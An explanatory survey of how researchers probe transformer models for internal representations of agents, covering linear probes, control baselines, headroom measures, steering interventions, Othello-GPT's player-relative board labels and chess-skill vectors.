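# Probing sequence and video models for internal representations of other agents and their goals

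## How a model that predicts behaviour can come to represent an agent, and how this is tested

A sequence model is a neural network that predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. The items can be words, moves in a board game, steps across a room or frames of video. Much of this data records somebody's choices, such as a player's moves or a writer's words. Researchers therefore ask whether a network that learns only to predict behaviour also comes to hold information about whoever is behaving, such as how strong a player is, where a walker is going or what a character in a story believes. That player, walker or character is the *represented agent*, as distinct from the model, which need not be an agent. The training data usually don't label these facts, so the network can learn information about them only because it helps predict the next item.

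### Inside a sequence model

Most current sequence models are *transformers*. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain how one works using the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one. Any information in the prompt that affects this prediction has to reach that final vector.

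The numbers that the network computes along the way are its *activations*. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay put once training ends. At each position the layers share one running vector, the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its state after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (all that attention and the small networks have added in layers 1 to ℓ)

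Here h_0 is the vector the position started with. A layer can only add to the stream, though what it adds may cancel something already there. Much research looks in this sum for a *direction*, a fixed combination of its numbers whose value rises and falls with some property of the input. Several directions together make a *subspace*, which can carry one kind of information separately from the rest. Barez and colleagues find good support for the claim that models store some concepts as directions, and substantial evidence against the stronger claim that they store all concepts that way. Failing to find a direction for a piece of information therefore does not prove that the information is absent.

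### Why prediction rewards guesses about agents

A *latent variable* is one that shaped the data but does not appear in them. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a story's setting: a reader who sees only the last few words, and has forgotten that the scene takes place in a bar, might continue it with a three-course menu. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) applies the same idea to people, who have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and then write. The training text preserves only the writing, but a model that has to continue "the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" will do better with some estimate of what else a believer in sentient rutabagas believes.

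Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, write such a prediction as a mixture. When the latent variable z has a limited number of possible values, the formula is

p(next item | history) = Σ_z p(next item | z, history) × p(z | history)

The probability of the next item given the history is the average of its probabilities under each possible value of z, weighted by how likely that value is given the history. Xie and colleagues considered whole documents, with z as a hidden theme or format that runs through each one. They assumed a model that fits its training distribution exactly, which real models only approximate.

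We can apply the formula to a small invented example. Visitors enter a hall with two doors at the far end, and half of them want each door. At each step, a visitor who wants the left door veers left, goes straight on or veers right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For a visitor who wants the right door, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The model is given only the steps, not which door each visitor wants.

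Under Bayes' rule, each observed step multiplies the odds on a goal by the step's probability under that goal divided by its probability under the other. A step to the left multiplies the odds on the left door by 0.6/0.1, which is 6. A step to the right divides them by 6, and a straight step does not change them. If a visitor goes left, left, right, the odds on the left door end up 6 times what they were at the start.

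| Steps so far | Odds, left door : right door | Probability of left door | Probability that the next step goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| left | 6 : 1 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| left, left | 36 : 1 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| left, left, right | 6 : 1 | 0.86 | 0.53 |

The last column is the mixture formula. After one step, for instance, it gives 0.86 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.53.

Training typically penalises a model for each prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. In this hall, a model that ignores goals can do no better than predict 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 at every step, for an average penalty of 1.10 per step. A model given the goal would average 0.90. Training favours inferring where people are going only through this difference of 0.2, and a model that infers the goal from the steps gains more of it as a walk goes on.

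The second and fourth rows of the table are identical apart from the steps. The odds are the same after one step left as after left, left, right, and so are the predictions about everything that follows. A model could therefore keep the odds and discard the path. A predictor's *belief state* is its probability distribution over the latent variables, given what it has seen (the term does not refer to what a character in a story believes). *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does. But if some visitors want the left door for the bus stop and others for the cigarette machine, and they all walk alike and do nothing else that the model sees, the model does not need to tell them apart to predict what it will see.

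The formula doesn't require a network to store p(z | history) in any particular place. A large enough table from step sequences to probabilities would give the same outputs without any entry for "door". A representation is *implicit* when information about an agent shows in the predictions but nobody has found a separate component that carries it. Finding out whether there is one requires examining the network's internals.

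Andreas trained an LSTM (an older kind of sequence network that carries one hidden state from item to item) on 10,000 articles from a toy encyclopedia. Each article was a string of propositions by one of three types of author. A-types believe one list of propositions, B-types believe another, and O-types believe both lists, including the contradictions. The network was not told which type wrote each article, but a linear classifier could identify the type from the hidden state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average state for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Classifying hidden states and resetting them are the two basic methods of the field, and they can mislead in different ways.

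### Probes

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a chosen property from a model's activations. To build one for the hall, a researcher would run the trained model, without changing it, on thousands of walks with known destinations and save the residual stream after the third step. They would then fit one weight for each number in the saved residual stream so that the weighted sum predicts the door, and test the probe on walks left out of the fitting.

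Part of a high probe score reflects information the model was given. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the hidden states of a deterministic model cannot contain information that was absent from its input. A probe can show how the model has reorganised that information, and in particular whether a simple readout can now recover something that took work to infer from the input.

One reason to keep the probe simple is that a powerful probe, given enough training examples, can do the inference itself, and its score then reflects the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed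 at this only by memorising words. The gap between the real score and the control score is the probe's *selectivity*. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so memorisation could account for almost all of its success. ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on the real task (97.2 against 96.6), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

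Control tasks work equally well for a model of agents if the researcher scrambles the right labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a version for properties that change along a sequence, in which the experimenters swapped whole tracks of labels between sequences and trained probes on the swapped labels. When the network had to track whether a count was odd or even, these probes scored within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%.

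However, this method assumes that the representations don't help the probe predict random tags, and representations that make each word easy to recognise do help. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed this assumption. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, although other tests had indicated that it was the least likely to learn the task by itself.

An easier comparison is a *random-network baseline*, which has the same architecture but untrained weights. Such a network still mixes its input into a long vector, and a probe can often recover the input from that vector. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) lists this among the known reasons why accuracy alone establishes little. The probe's accuracy on the untrained network comes from the input and the architecture, so only accuracy above that baseline can come from learning.

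### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Neither check fully handles inputs that reveal the answer. If nearly all the visitors who want the left door carry umbrellas, and the umbrellas are in the data, a probe can decode "left door" from a model that has inferred nothing about goals. Testing the probe on random tags will not detect this, because the correlation between umbrellas and the left door is real.

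Garg's remedy is to place each probe score between two others. The *floor* is the best score available from a stated set of simple inputs. The *ceiling* is the best score available from everything the model received. The distance between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the hall example, the simple input is the most recent step. The best rule based on it guesses left after a step to the left, right after a step to the right, and at random after a straight one. This rule picks the correct door in 75% of cases, which sets the floor. The best rule using all three steps compares the number of steps each way and is correct in 87.8% of cases. If a probe on the model's activations scores 85%, then U = (0.85 − 0.75) / (0.878 − 0.75), or about 0.78, and the model seems to have combined evidence across steps. If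 umbrellas that indicate the correct door 85% of the time are added to the scene and included among the simple inputs, the floor rises to at least 85% and U falls to zero or below. The same probe score is then no evidence of inference.

The same arithmetic applies to Andreas's 98%. Suppose that each token in the toy encyclopedia was a whole proposition and that the two lists were equally long with no overlap. A perfect reader of five propositions would then fail only when an O-type author happened to draw all five from one list, and would be right 97.9% of the time. The probe was therefore about as accurate as possible, but a simple tally of which lists the five propositions came from would do equally well. On these assumptions, the 98% is evidence only that the network kept the tally in an accessible form. The 89% from the reset state is better evidence.

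Headroom can disappear in two ways. The property may hardly depend on the latent variable, in which case the floor rises towards the ceiling. For example, the time a visitor takes to cross the hall may depend mostly on walking speed and very little on the choice of door. Or the evidence may hardly reveal the latent variable, as when both groups of visitors walk almost alike, and the ceiling then falls towards the floor.

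Garg demonstrates the danger on small transformers that learned to pool the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies well, the model has to infer how much the true effect varies between them. Garg probed for the total precision of the studies and measured R², the share of a quantity's variation that a prediction accounts for. When the test data shifted towards noisier studies, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the model's prediction error grew 12- to 15-fold. R² fell because the data had become less informative. The exact ceiling dropped from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, so U went from 0.78 to 0.82. The model was extracting about the same share of the information that remained, although R² alone would suggest that its representation had degraded.

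Garg also recomputed floors for well-known published probes, including those for the board in models of the game Othello and for the personal attributes of chatbot users. Simple descriptions of the input accounted for much of some scores. Probes for the location of places in New York City had R² values of 0.22 and 0.36 on two sizes of the Llama-2 language model, while a predictor using only short letter sequences from the place names reached 0.33. Probes for the truth of statements did much better than their floors. In one test, a probe trained on comparisons of numbers judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier given only the wording got 49%.

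U depends on what the researcher counts as simple when setting the floor, and a critic can always propose a richer one. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the scores, or reporting several floors of increasing strength. Among the published language-model probes, the ceiling is known only for Othello, where the moves determine the board. Garg sets it to 1 for the rest, so their U values are approximate. Even a U of 1 would not show that the model uses the information.

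### Interventions

An *intervention* changes activations to see whether behaviour changes in the expected way. The experimenter can overwrite a state, as Andreas did, delete a component from it, or add a vector, which is called *steering*. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steering method, which averages the activations over inputs that show a concept, subtracts the average over inputs that lack it, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs.

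They also propose that examples in the prompt supply evidence, as steps do in the hall, while steering shifts the odds the model starts from. If steering set the starting odds at 1 : 6 against the left door, a visitor who went left, left, right would end up at even odds. Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 128 sample answers in the voice of a persona (a psychopath, say) and steering vectors of different strengths. At strengths left out of the fitting, their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers. However, the formula was fitted to outputs, and a model could behave as though it were updating odds without storing them in any one place.

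Interventions matter because a model may carry information that it never uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects truth in the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to split the activations into 16,384 features, few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly each affected the model's true-or-false answer. The top hundred in each ranking shared only 12 features. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for random features. The gap shrank when they ranked features on one half of the data and tested on the other (12.2% against 8.5%), so the ordering is better established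 than the size of the gap.

A probe that finds the right answer when a model gets it wrong does not by itself show that the model left the information unused. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the last layer found the right answer on 73.9% of trials where the model had given a wrong one, and takes this as support for information being "present but not used". *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample to this kind of inference, in which a model always chooses answer zero while its score for the other answer tracks the truth perfectly. A probe of the activations is right on every error, but the right answer can also be read from the scores, so the information reached the output and only the final choice failed to reflect it.

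The results of interventions can also be misread. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only place where refusal is represented. If an experimenter deletes one direction and the behaviour persists, the model may have a second copy of the representation. *Refit the Probe* calls such a deletion "not a necessity test" in its full title. A large enough change to the activations will also disrupt almost any behaviour, so Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "true" or "false" after each deletion, and compared the deletions with random ones of equal size.

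### When information counts as representation

In machine-learning papers, "representation" often means any internal state. Philosophers of cognitive science have stricter requirements, which Harding (2023) turned into tests for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Under Harding's three criteria, activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

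A successful probe meets the first criterion. For the second, Harding asks for an intervention that makes the property harder for every plausible probe to read but leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. A plausible probe is roughly linear and no larger than necessary. If performance gets worse after the intervention, the system was using the information. Such an intervention is hard to make because one vector carries many properties, and editing one can damage others.

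One of Harding's three criteria is that a representation can misrepresent, because representations should explain failures as well as successes. For example, a model that wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical may have taken "waltzes" for a verb. In the hall, one in a hundred visitors who want the right door begins with two steps to the left. A good model then gives odds of 36 to 1 in favour of the wrong door and bases its next prediction on that mistake. This fits Harding's description of misrepresentation, since the later processing treats the visitor as having a goal the visitor does not have. But the model inferred correctly from misleading evidence, and Harding notes that some philosophers would not count such a case as misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation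 can still support reliable success. It also objects to tying representation to one task, as Harding does, because that makes claims about representation less general. Whether or not the criterion belongs in the definition, it suggests a good experiment, which is to find cases where the probe's reading differs from the truth and check which of the two the model's predictions follow.

Herrmann and Levinstein set conditions for something more specific, a model's own belief that a sentence is true. They require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all as matters of degree. Accuracy and use correspond closely to Harding's first two criteria, and they consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant. Coherence means that the decoded beliefs should be logically consistent and should not change when a sentence is rephrased. In earlier work, the two tested probes that scored over 80%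 on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Uniformity means that one way of decoding should work across subjects. They admit that this requirement is partly for the convenience of researchers, but it also applies well to representations of agents. A probe for goals that works in one environment and fails in the next has probably detected a feature of the first environment rather than the agent's goal.

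All of these conditions concern properties rather than the agent that has them. If two visitors are in the hall at once, each heading for a different door, a probe might read both "left" and "right" from the activations even if nothing there links each destination to the right visitor. This link between a property and its owner is called *binding*. A *role*, such as "the visitor who moves next", also differs from *identity*, because the two visitors take turns filling the role, while each remains the same visitor from start to finish. A model could pass every test above by working out the correct destination of whoever moves next afresh from the steps each time, without keeping a lasting record of either visitor.

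## Whose turn it is: players in board-game models

Othello players alternate in the role of player to move, but each keeps the same identity, and normally the same colour, throughout the game. A network that predicts the next move might track the role, the identities or both. Researchers have studied this most closely in a small transformer called Othello-GPT, and nearly all their findings concern the role.

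### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello players place discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap a straight line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player who cannot do this must pass. Because one move can change discs on the far side of the board, a list of moves does not directly show who owns which square.

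Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT only on such lists, which don't include player names, colours or the board. The network has 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and its vocabulary consists of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

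On games outside its training set, the version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its first choice 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation does not explain this low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing a quarter of the game tree, all the games that begin with one particular move of the four possible openings, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

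Most later work uses the version trained on random games, which limits what it can show about players. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, checked a public collection of these games and found that after each common five-move opening, the next move did not differ detectably from a uniform choice among the legal moves. A player who picks legal moves at random is not trying to win and has no skill or style, so Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, did not look for strategic concepts in this network. The only facts about the players that help predict the next move are whose turn it is and who owns each disc.

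### Black and white, mine and yours

Li and colleagues first trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Their best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% from an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong on more than 25%. They concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

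Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, traced the difficulty to the labels. The clue was a neuron that was active on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 black, and on even moves when D1 was black and E2 white. Black normally makes the odd moves, so in both cases the piece on E2 belonged to the player to move and the piece on D1 to the opponent.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023) labelled each Othello square "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player to move. A linear probe reached 99.5% accuracy on these labels, against about 75% on the colour labels. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023) trained their own copy of the network and got almost identical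 figures. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) extended the original experiments to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that these models learn about the board as well as the moves.

The choice of labels matters so much because a disc's colour depends on two facts at once.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
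| black | player to move | black |
| black | opponent | white |
| white | player to move | white |
| white | opponent | black |

This pattern is an *exclusive-or*. The disc is white if either white is to move or the disc belongs to the opponent, but not both. Otherwise it is black. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Given these two numbers, a linear probe computes a·m + b·p + k and classifies the disc as black when the result is positive. To get the first and last rows right, a + b + k and −a − b + k must both be positive, and adding them gives 2k > 0. To get the middle rows right, −a + b + k and a − b + k must both be negative, which gives 2k < 0. No choice of a, b and k satisfies both conditions. If the four cases are equally common, ordinary training will push a, b and k towards zero, and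 the probe will do no better than chance.

Over a 60-move game, about 47% of the squares are empty on average. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right on about 73% of squares (47% plus half of the other 53%), which explains the figure of 75%.

A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two facts, and Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe did so. If that is right, the activations also carry information about whether black or white is to move. This information is of little use for predicting legal moves, because they stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. The labels "mine" and "yours" also don't stay with one player through the game. A black disc that nobody captures switches between them whenever the turn changes.

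### How much of the score comes from the moves alone

Garg's audit of published probes compared these scores with a baseline classifier that is given information about who placed each disc but never works out any captures. With squares labeled black, white or empty, the baseline classified 80% correctly and the linear probe 74%, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network has worked out any captures. With squares labeled mine, yours or empty, the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

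Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white recovered only 45% of the headroom, probably because it was weaker than the one Li and colleagues used. Their reported accuracy of 98.3% would be about 91% on the same scale.

The audit gives good evidence that the network computes captures, but much less evidence about how it represents the players. Garg's simple classifier is already given who placed each disc, so the headroom over it consists almost entirely of what happened to the discs afterwards. A probe for whose turn it is would have no headroom in an ordinary game, because counting the moves gives the answer.

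### How the network works out ownership and uses it

Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads in the first layer attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. Both kinds switch between odd and even positions as the game proceeds. Hazineh and colleagues classified all the heads in their network this way and found that the two kinds made up nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers but only about a quarter of those in the eighth.

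A transformer has too few layers to update the board move by move through a 60-move game, as a person would, so, as Nanda points out, it has to compute the board at every position in parallel. The attention heads are consistent with this. At each position, the network seems to sort all the earlier moves again into those made by the player to move and those made by the opponent, so it doesn't need to keep a running record of black and white.

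To test whether the network uses the ownership labels, Nanda and colleagues chose a disc and added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction for its square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the network's top moves with the moves that would be legal if the disc had changed owner, counting both illegal moves the network included and legal moves it left out as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.7 to 0.1. Li and colleagues had obtained almost the same result (from 2.68 to 0.12) with a more elaborate method that repeatedly adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe produced the desired output. Their method also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

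Hazineh and colleagues intervened on one layer at a time and found that the middle layers mattered most. Disc ownership is about as easy to read from the last two layers as from any others, yet changing it there had no visible effect on the next move. They attribute this to the network finishing its representation of the board by the middle layers and using it there. They also trained a single-layer network, which predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from this network, but editing that representation did not change its moves in the expected way.

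### One set of labels for the whole board

A standard linear probe for the board uses 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. The probe does not connect the "mine" direction for D1 with the "mine" direction for E2, but the two directions should be related if the network has anything like a general concept of the player to move.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built this relation into a new kind of probe. The probe learns a vector r_s for each square and a vector f_c for each of the three labels, which all the squares share. It also learns a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix B. The score for label c on square s is then

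score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

The square and label vectors are the same for every game, while B depends on the position and binds each square to its label. The probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the standard probe. The label vectors needed only two dimensions, one that mainly separates empty squares from occupied ones and one that separates the discs of the player to move from the opponent's. When Lee and colleagues changed a label in B and translated the change back into activations, the network's errors on the edited board fell almost to zero, even when they edited several squares at once.

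The saving in parameters is smaller than it looks. A standard probe's answer depends only on the differences between a square's three scores, so a third of its parameters are redundant and 65,536 would be enough. With 64 numbers in each square vector, the new probe could imitate any standard probe, whether or not the network shares labels between squares. The version with 56,582 parameters uses 52 numbers, which is only slight compression. The square vectors themselves are better evidence of shared structure, because they form a pattern that reflects the rows and columns of the board.

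The shared label for the player to move is the closest thing to a represented player that anyone has found in Othello-GPT. It groups everything on the board that belongs to one side, but the group has no other properties, and the label passes to the other side with the next move. The same kind of label appears in a chess network trained on human games, so it is not peculiar to random play. In that network, Karvonen and colleagues found a feature for a knight on f3 that belongs to the player to move.

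Interventions so far have changed the owner of one or a few discs. To give the turn to the other player, an intervention would have to swap the labels on all the occupied squares together. If the network then predicted the other player's legal moves, that would be the most direct evidence yet that these labels encode the role.

### Moving out of turn, and the bag of heuristics

Cao and colleagues used illegal moves to test how the network treats turns. They sorted these into moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal if it were the other player's turn. For each of many positions, they took the move actually played and one illegal move of each kind, which gave four inputs that differed only in the last move. A linear probe on the activations after that move classified it as legal or as one of the three illegal kinds with 77.6% accuracy, compared with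 25% for guessing.

To recognise a move out of turn, the probe needs information about which discs belong to the player who should be moving and which to the opponent, so the result is some evidence that the network's activations reflect whose turn it is. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses this information. They also had the network generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and 885 contained only legal moves. Li and colleagues found a much lower error rate, but they checked only the network's most probable move at each step. The two results are consistent because a small chance of an illegal move at each step adds up over 58 moves.

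Some researchers who have examined Othello-GPT's neurons think this account makes the network sound too orderly. They argue that it works out the board with a *bag of heuristics*, many separate rules that each apply to a small part of the board. The neuron that led Nanda to the new labels is a good example of such a rule, since it depends on who owns two or three particular squares. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a more general method.

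Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about move 30, the network sometimes had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read correctly. This became more common towards the end of the game. They suggest that simpler checks may be enough late in the game, because empty squares are more likely to be legal as the board fills up. But when they edited the network's internal representation of the board in 1,000 late positions, its predictions still followed the edits, with an average of 0.112 errors, so it apparently uses the board even where a shortcut is available.

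The objection barely weakens the finding about ownership, because rules of this kind take "mine" and "yours" as inputs. But it is a reason to doubt that the network represents two players. If the network computes the board state with hundreds of local rules, "the opponent" may be only a label that many of them use.

### When a player has to pass

Odd and even move numbers identify the player to move only while the players alternate. Suppose black makes move 41 and leaves white without a legal reply. White passes, black also makes move 42, and from then on black has the even moves and white the odd ones until someone passes again.

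The training lists do not mark passes. As Cao and colleagues note, the same colour moves twice in a row. Their network's vocabulary includes a token for passing, but their games never use it. They therefore replayed every game to find out whose turn it was instead of relying on the move number. To predict move 42, the network similarly needs some way of detecting that white cannot move.

Forced passes are valuable because they make it possible to do better than counting moves, which ordinary games don't. After a single pass, counting moves always gives the wrong player, and the correct answer depends on the board.

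The published probe scores do not show whether the network tracks odd and even positions or whose turn it actually is. Nanda and colleagues assigned "mine" and "yours" by odd and even position, while Cao and colleagues assigned them by replaying the game. After one pass, the two sets of labels disagree about every disc on the board. Linear probes for both sets still reached about 99.4% at the same layer, probably because too few positions come after a pass to affect the average. Cao and colleagues discarded 1,234 of the 56,000 positions in games the network generated, some because of a forced pass and others because the game had already become illegal. Forced passes therefore occurred at no more than about 2% of positions. Cao and colleagues also excluded forced passes when they classified illegal moves, so their test for out-of-turn moves omits the positions where the turn is hardest to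 work out.

The network's legal moves are a better clue. Its error rate of 0.01% covers every step of the test games, presumably including the passes. If players had to pass at even one position in a thousand, a network that ignored passes would probably have made far more errors. So Othello-GPT seems to handle most passes, though perhaps without representing whose turn it is. Passes tend to come late, when a large share of the few remaining squares may be legal, so a network can predict a legal move even if it has the wrong player.

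Positions that follow exactly one pass would allow an easy, direct test. An experimenter would read the ownership labels at these positions with an existing probe and compare them with two sets of labels, one based on the actual player to move and the other on whether the move number is odd or even. If the probe's labels match the first set, the network has inferred whose turn it is from the board. If they match the second, "mine" refers to a count of moves, which coincides with a player only while the players alternate. The attention heads give some reason to expect the second result, because a head that attends to every other position will mix the two players' moves after a pass, but the low error rate is a reason to expect the first.

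### When the players swap seats

Because players sometimes have to pass, the move number alone doesn't determine which colour is to move. Distinguishing a player from a colour requires games in which the players swap seats. Suppose Ann plays black and Ben plays white, and they swap after move 20. If both pick legal moves at random, every list of moves is as likely as it would have been without the swap. No network could detect the swap, and a probe for "Ann is to move" could do no better than a guess based on the colour to move and prior knowledge of the seating. This would not be a failure of Othello-GPT, since nothing in its training data distinguishes Ann from Ben.

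Championship players differ from one another, and a swap between a cautious player and a reckless one might be detectable in the moves. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games is poorly suited to testing this, because it models the game much less accurately than the version trained on synthetic games. Its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe of its activations misclassified 9.4% of squares.

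Cao and colleagues also cite a finding that this version may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. The same version produces mostly invalid games if an experimenter replaces even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that it has memorised common sequences. Memorisation seems a more likely explanation for the first finding than that the network keeps track of the players, although the way people reached a position is evidence about what they will do next. A fair test of player tracking would need a network that follows the board reliably and players whose differences affect how they move.

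## How well a player plays and what a player knows

Chess moves reflect differences between players, unlike the moves of the random players behind most of the Othello games. Strong and weak chess players often choose different moves in the same position, so estimating a player's skill helps a model predict moves. Skill is a *trait*, a property that a player keeps from move to move and usually from game to game, whereas a goal, such as winning the opponent's queen, may last only a few moves. Knowledge is more specific than skill, since two equally strong players can have different weaknesses, such as overlooking knights or playing endings badly.

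Chess also supplies a number for skill. In the Elo rating system, which *AlphaDDA* (2021) summarises, player A's chance of beating player B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 500 points gives a chance of about 95%. The formula is only approximate for ratings from Lichess, the free chess website that supplies most of the research data, because Lichess uses a related system.

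### Reading skill from the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million Lichess games. The input was the written record of each game, one character at a time, without the board or the players' ratings.

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating between turns 25 and 35, when there have been enough moves to give some evidence of skill. The average error was 150 points, but it was only 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range is rarely far off. Karvonen therefore switched to the easier task of classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network, against 69.3% on an untrained copy. For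 the 8-layer network, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%.

The gap of about 20 points between the trained and untrained networks is good evidence that training made skill easier for a probe to decode. It doesn't show how finely the network distinguishes skill levels, because the test leaves out the range where most players are. The untrained network is also a weak baseline. A stricter test would measure how much the probe improves on predictions from simple features of the game, such as the opening and the number of pieces each side has lost.

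How much a game can reveal about a player's rating is also unknown, but systems built to estimate ratings give some idea. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, trained a network to do this. Its average error was 182 points with the players' clock times and 239 with only the moves, compared with 346 for always guessing the mean rating. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) reports a method that identified a chess player's exact rank 32.2% of the time from one sample of play and 86.2% from twenty. Even a very good model must therefore leave a lot of uncertainty about a player when it has only the moves of one game.

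Karvonen's skill probe worked best at the last layer, while board probes worked best about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through the network. Karvonen suggests that the network first computes the board state and some candidate moves, then uses its skill estimate to help choose among them. The difference in layers only weakly supports this, because skill probes on the untrained networks also improved with depth, which Karvonen could not explain.

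### Adding and subtracting skill

To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen made a steering vector in the usual way, from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. Karvonen added this *skill vector* to the residual stream or subtracted it while the network played 5,000 games per condition against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300. Some games began from the usual starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the network's score as a percentage, counting a draw as half a win.

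| Network and starting position | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The Elo formula puts these changes on one scale. For the 16-layer network, adding the vector was equivalent to gaining roughly 230 rating points after random moves but only about 23 from the standard position. From the standard position, subtracting the vector was equivalent to losing about 490 points.

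The large loss is the least informative of these figures, because almost any damage to a network will make it play worse, although Karvonen did find that at least 98% of its moves remained legal. The gain after random moves is much harder to explain as damage. Karvonen's explanation is that 20 random moves look like very weak play, so the network predicts more weak moves. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. On this explanation, the vector cancels a misleading estimate of skill and recovers an ability the network already had. An ordinary game produces no such misleading estimate, and the average player in the training data, rated about 1690, was already stronger than the network could be.

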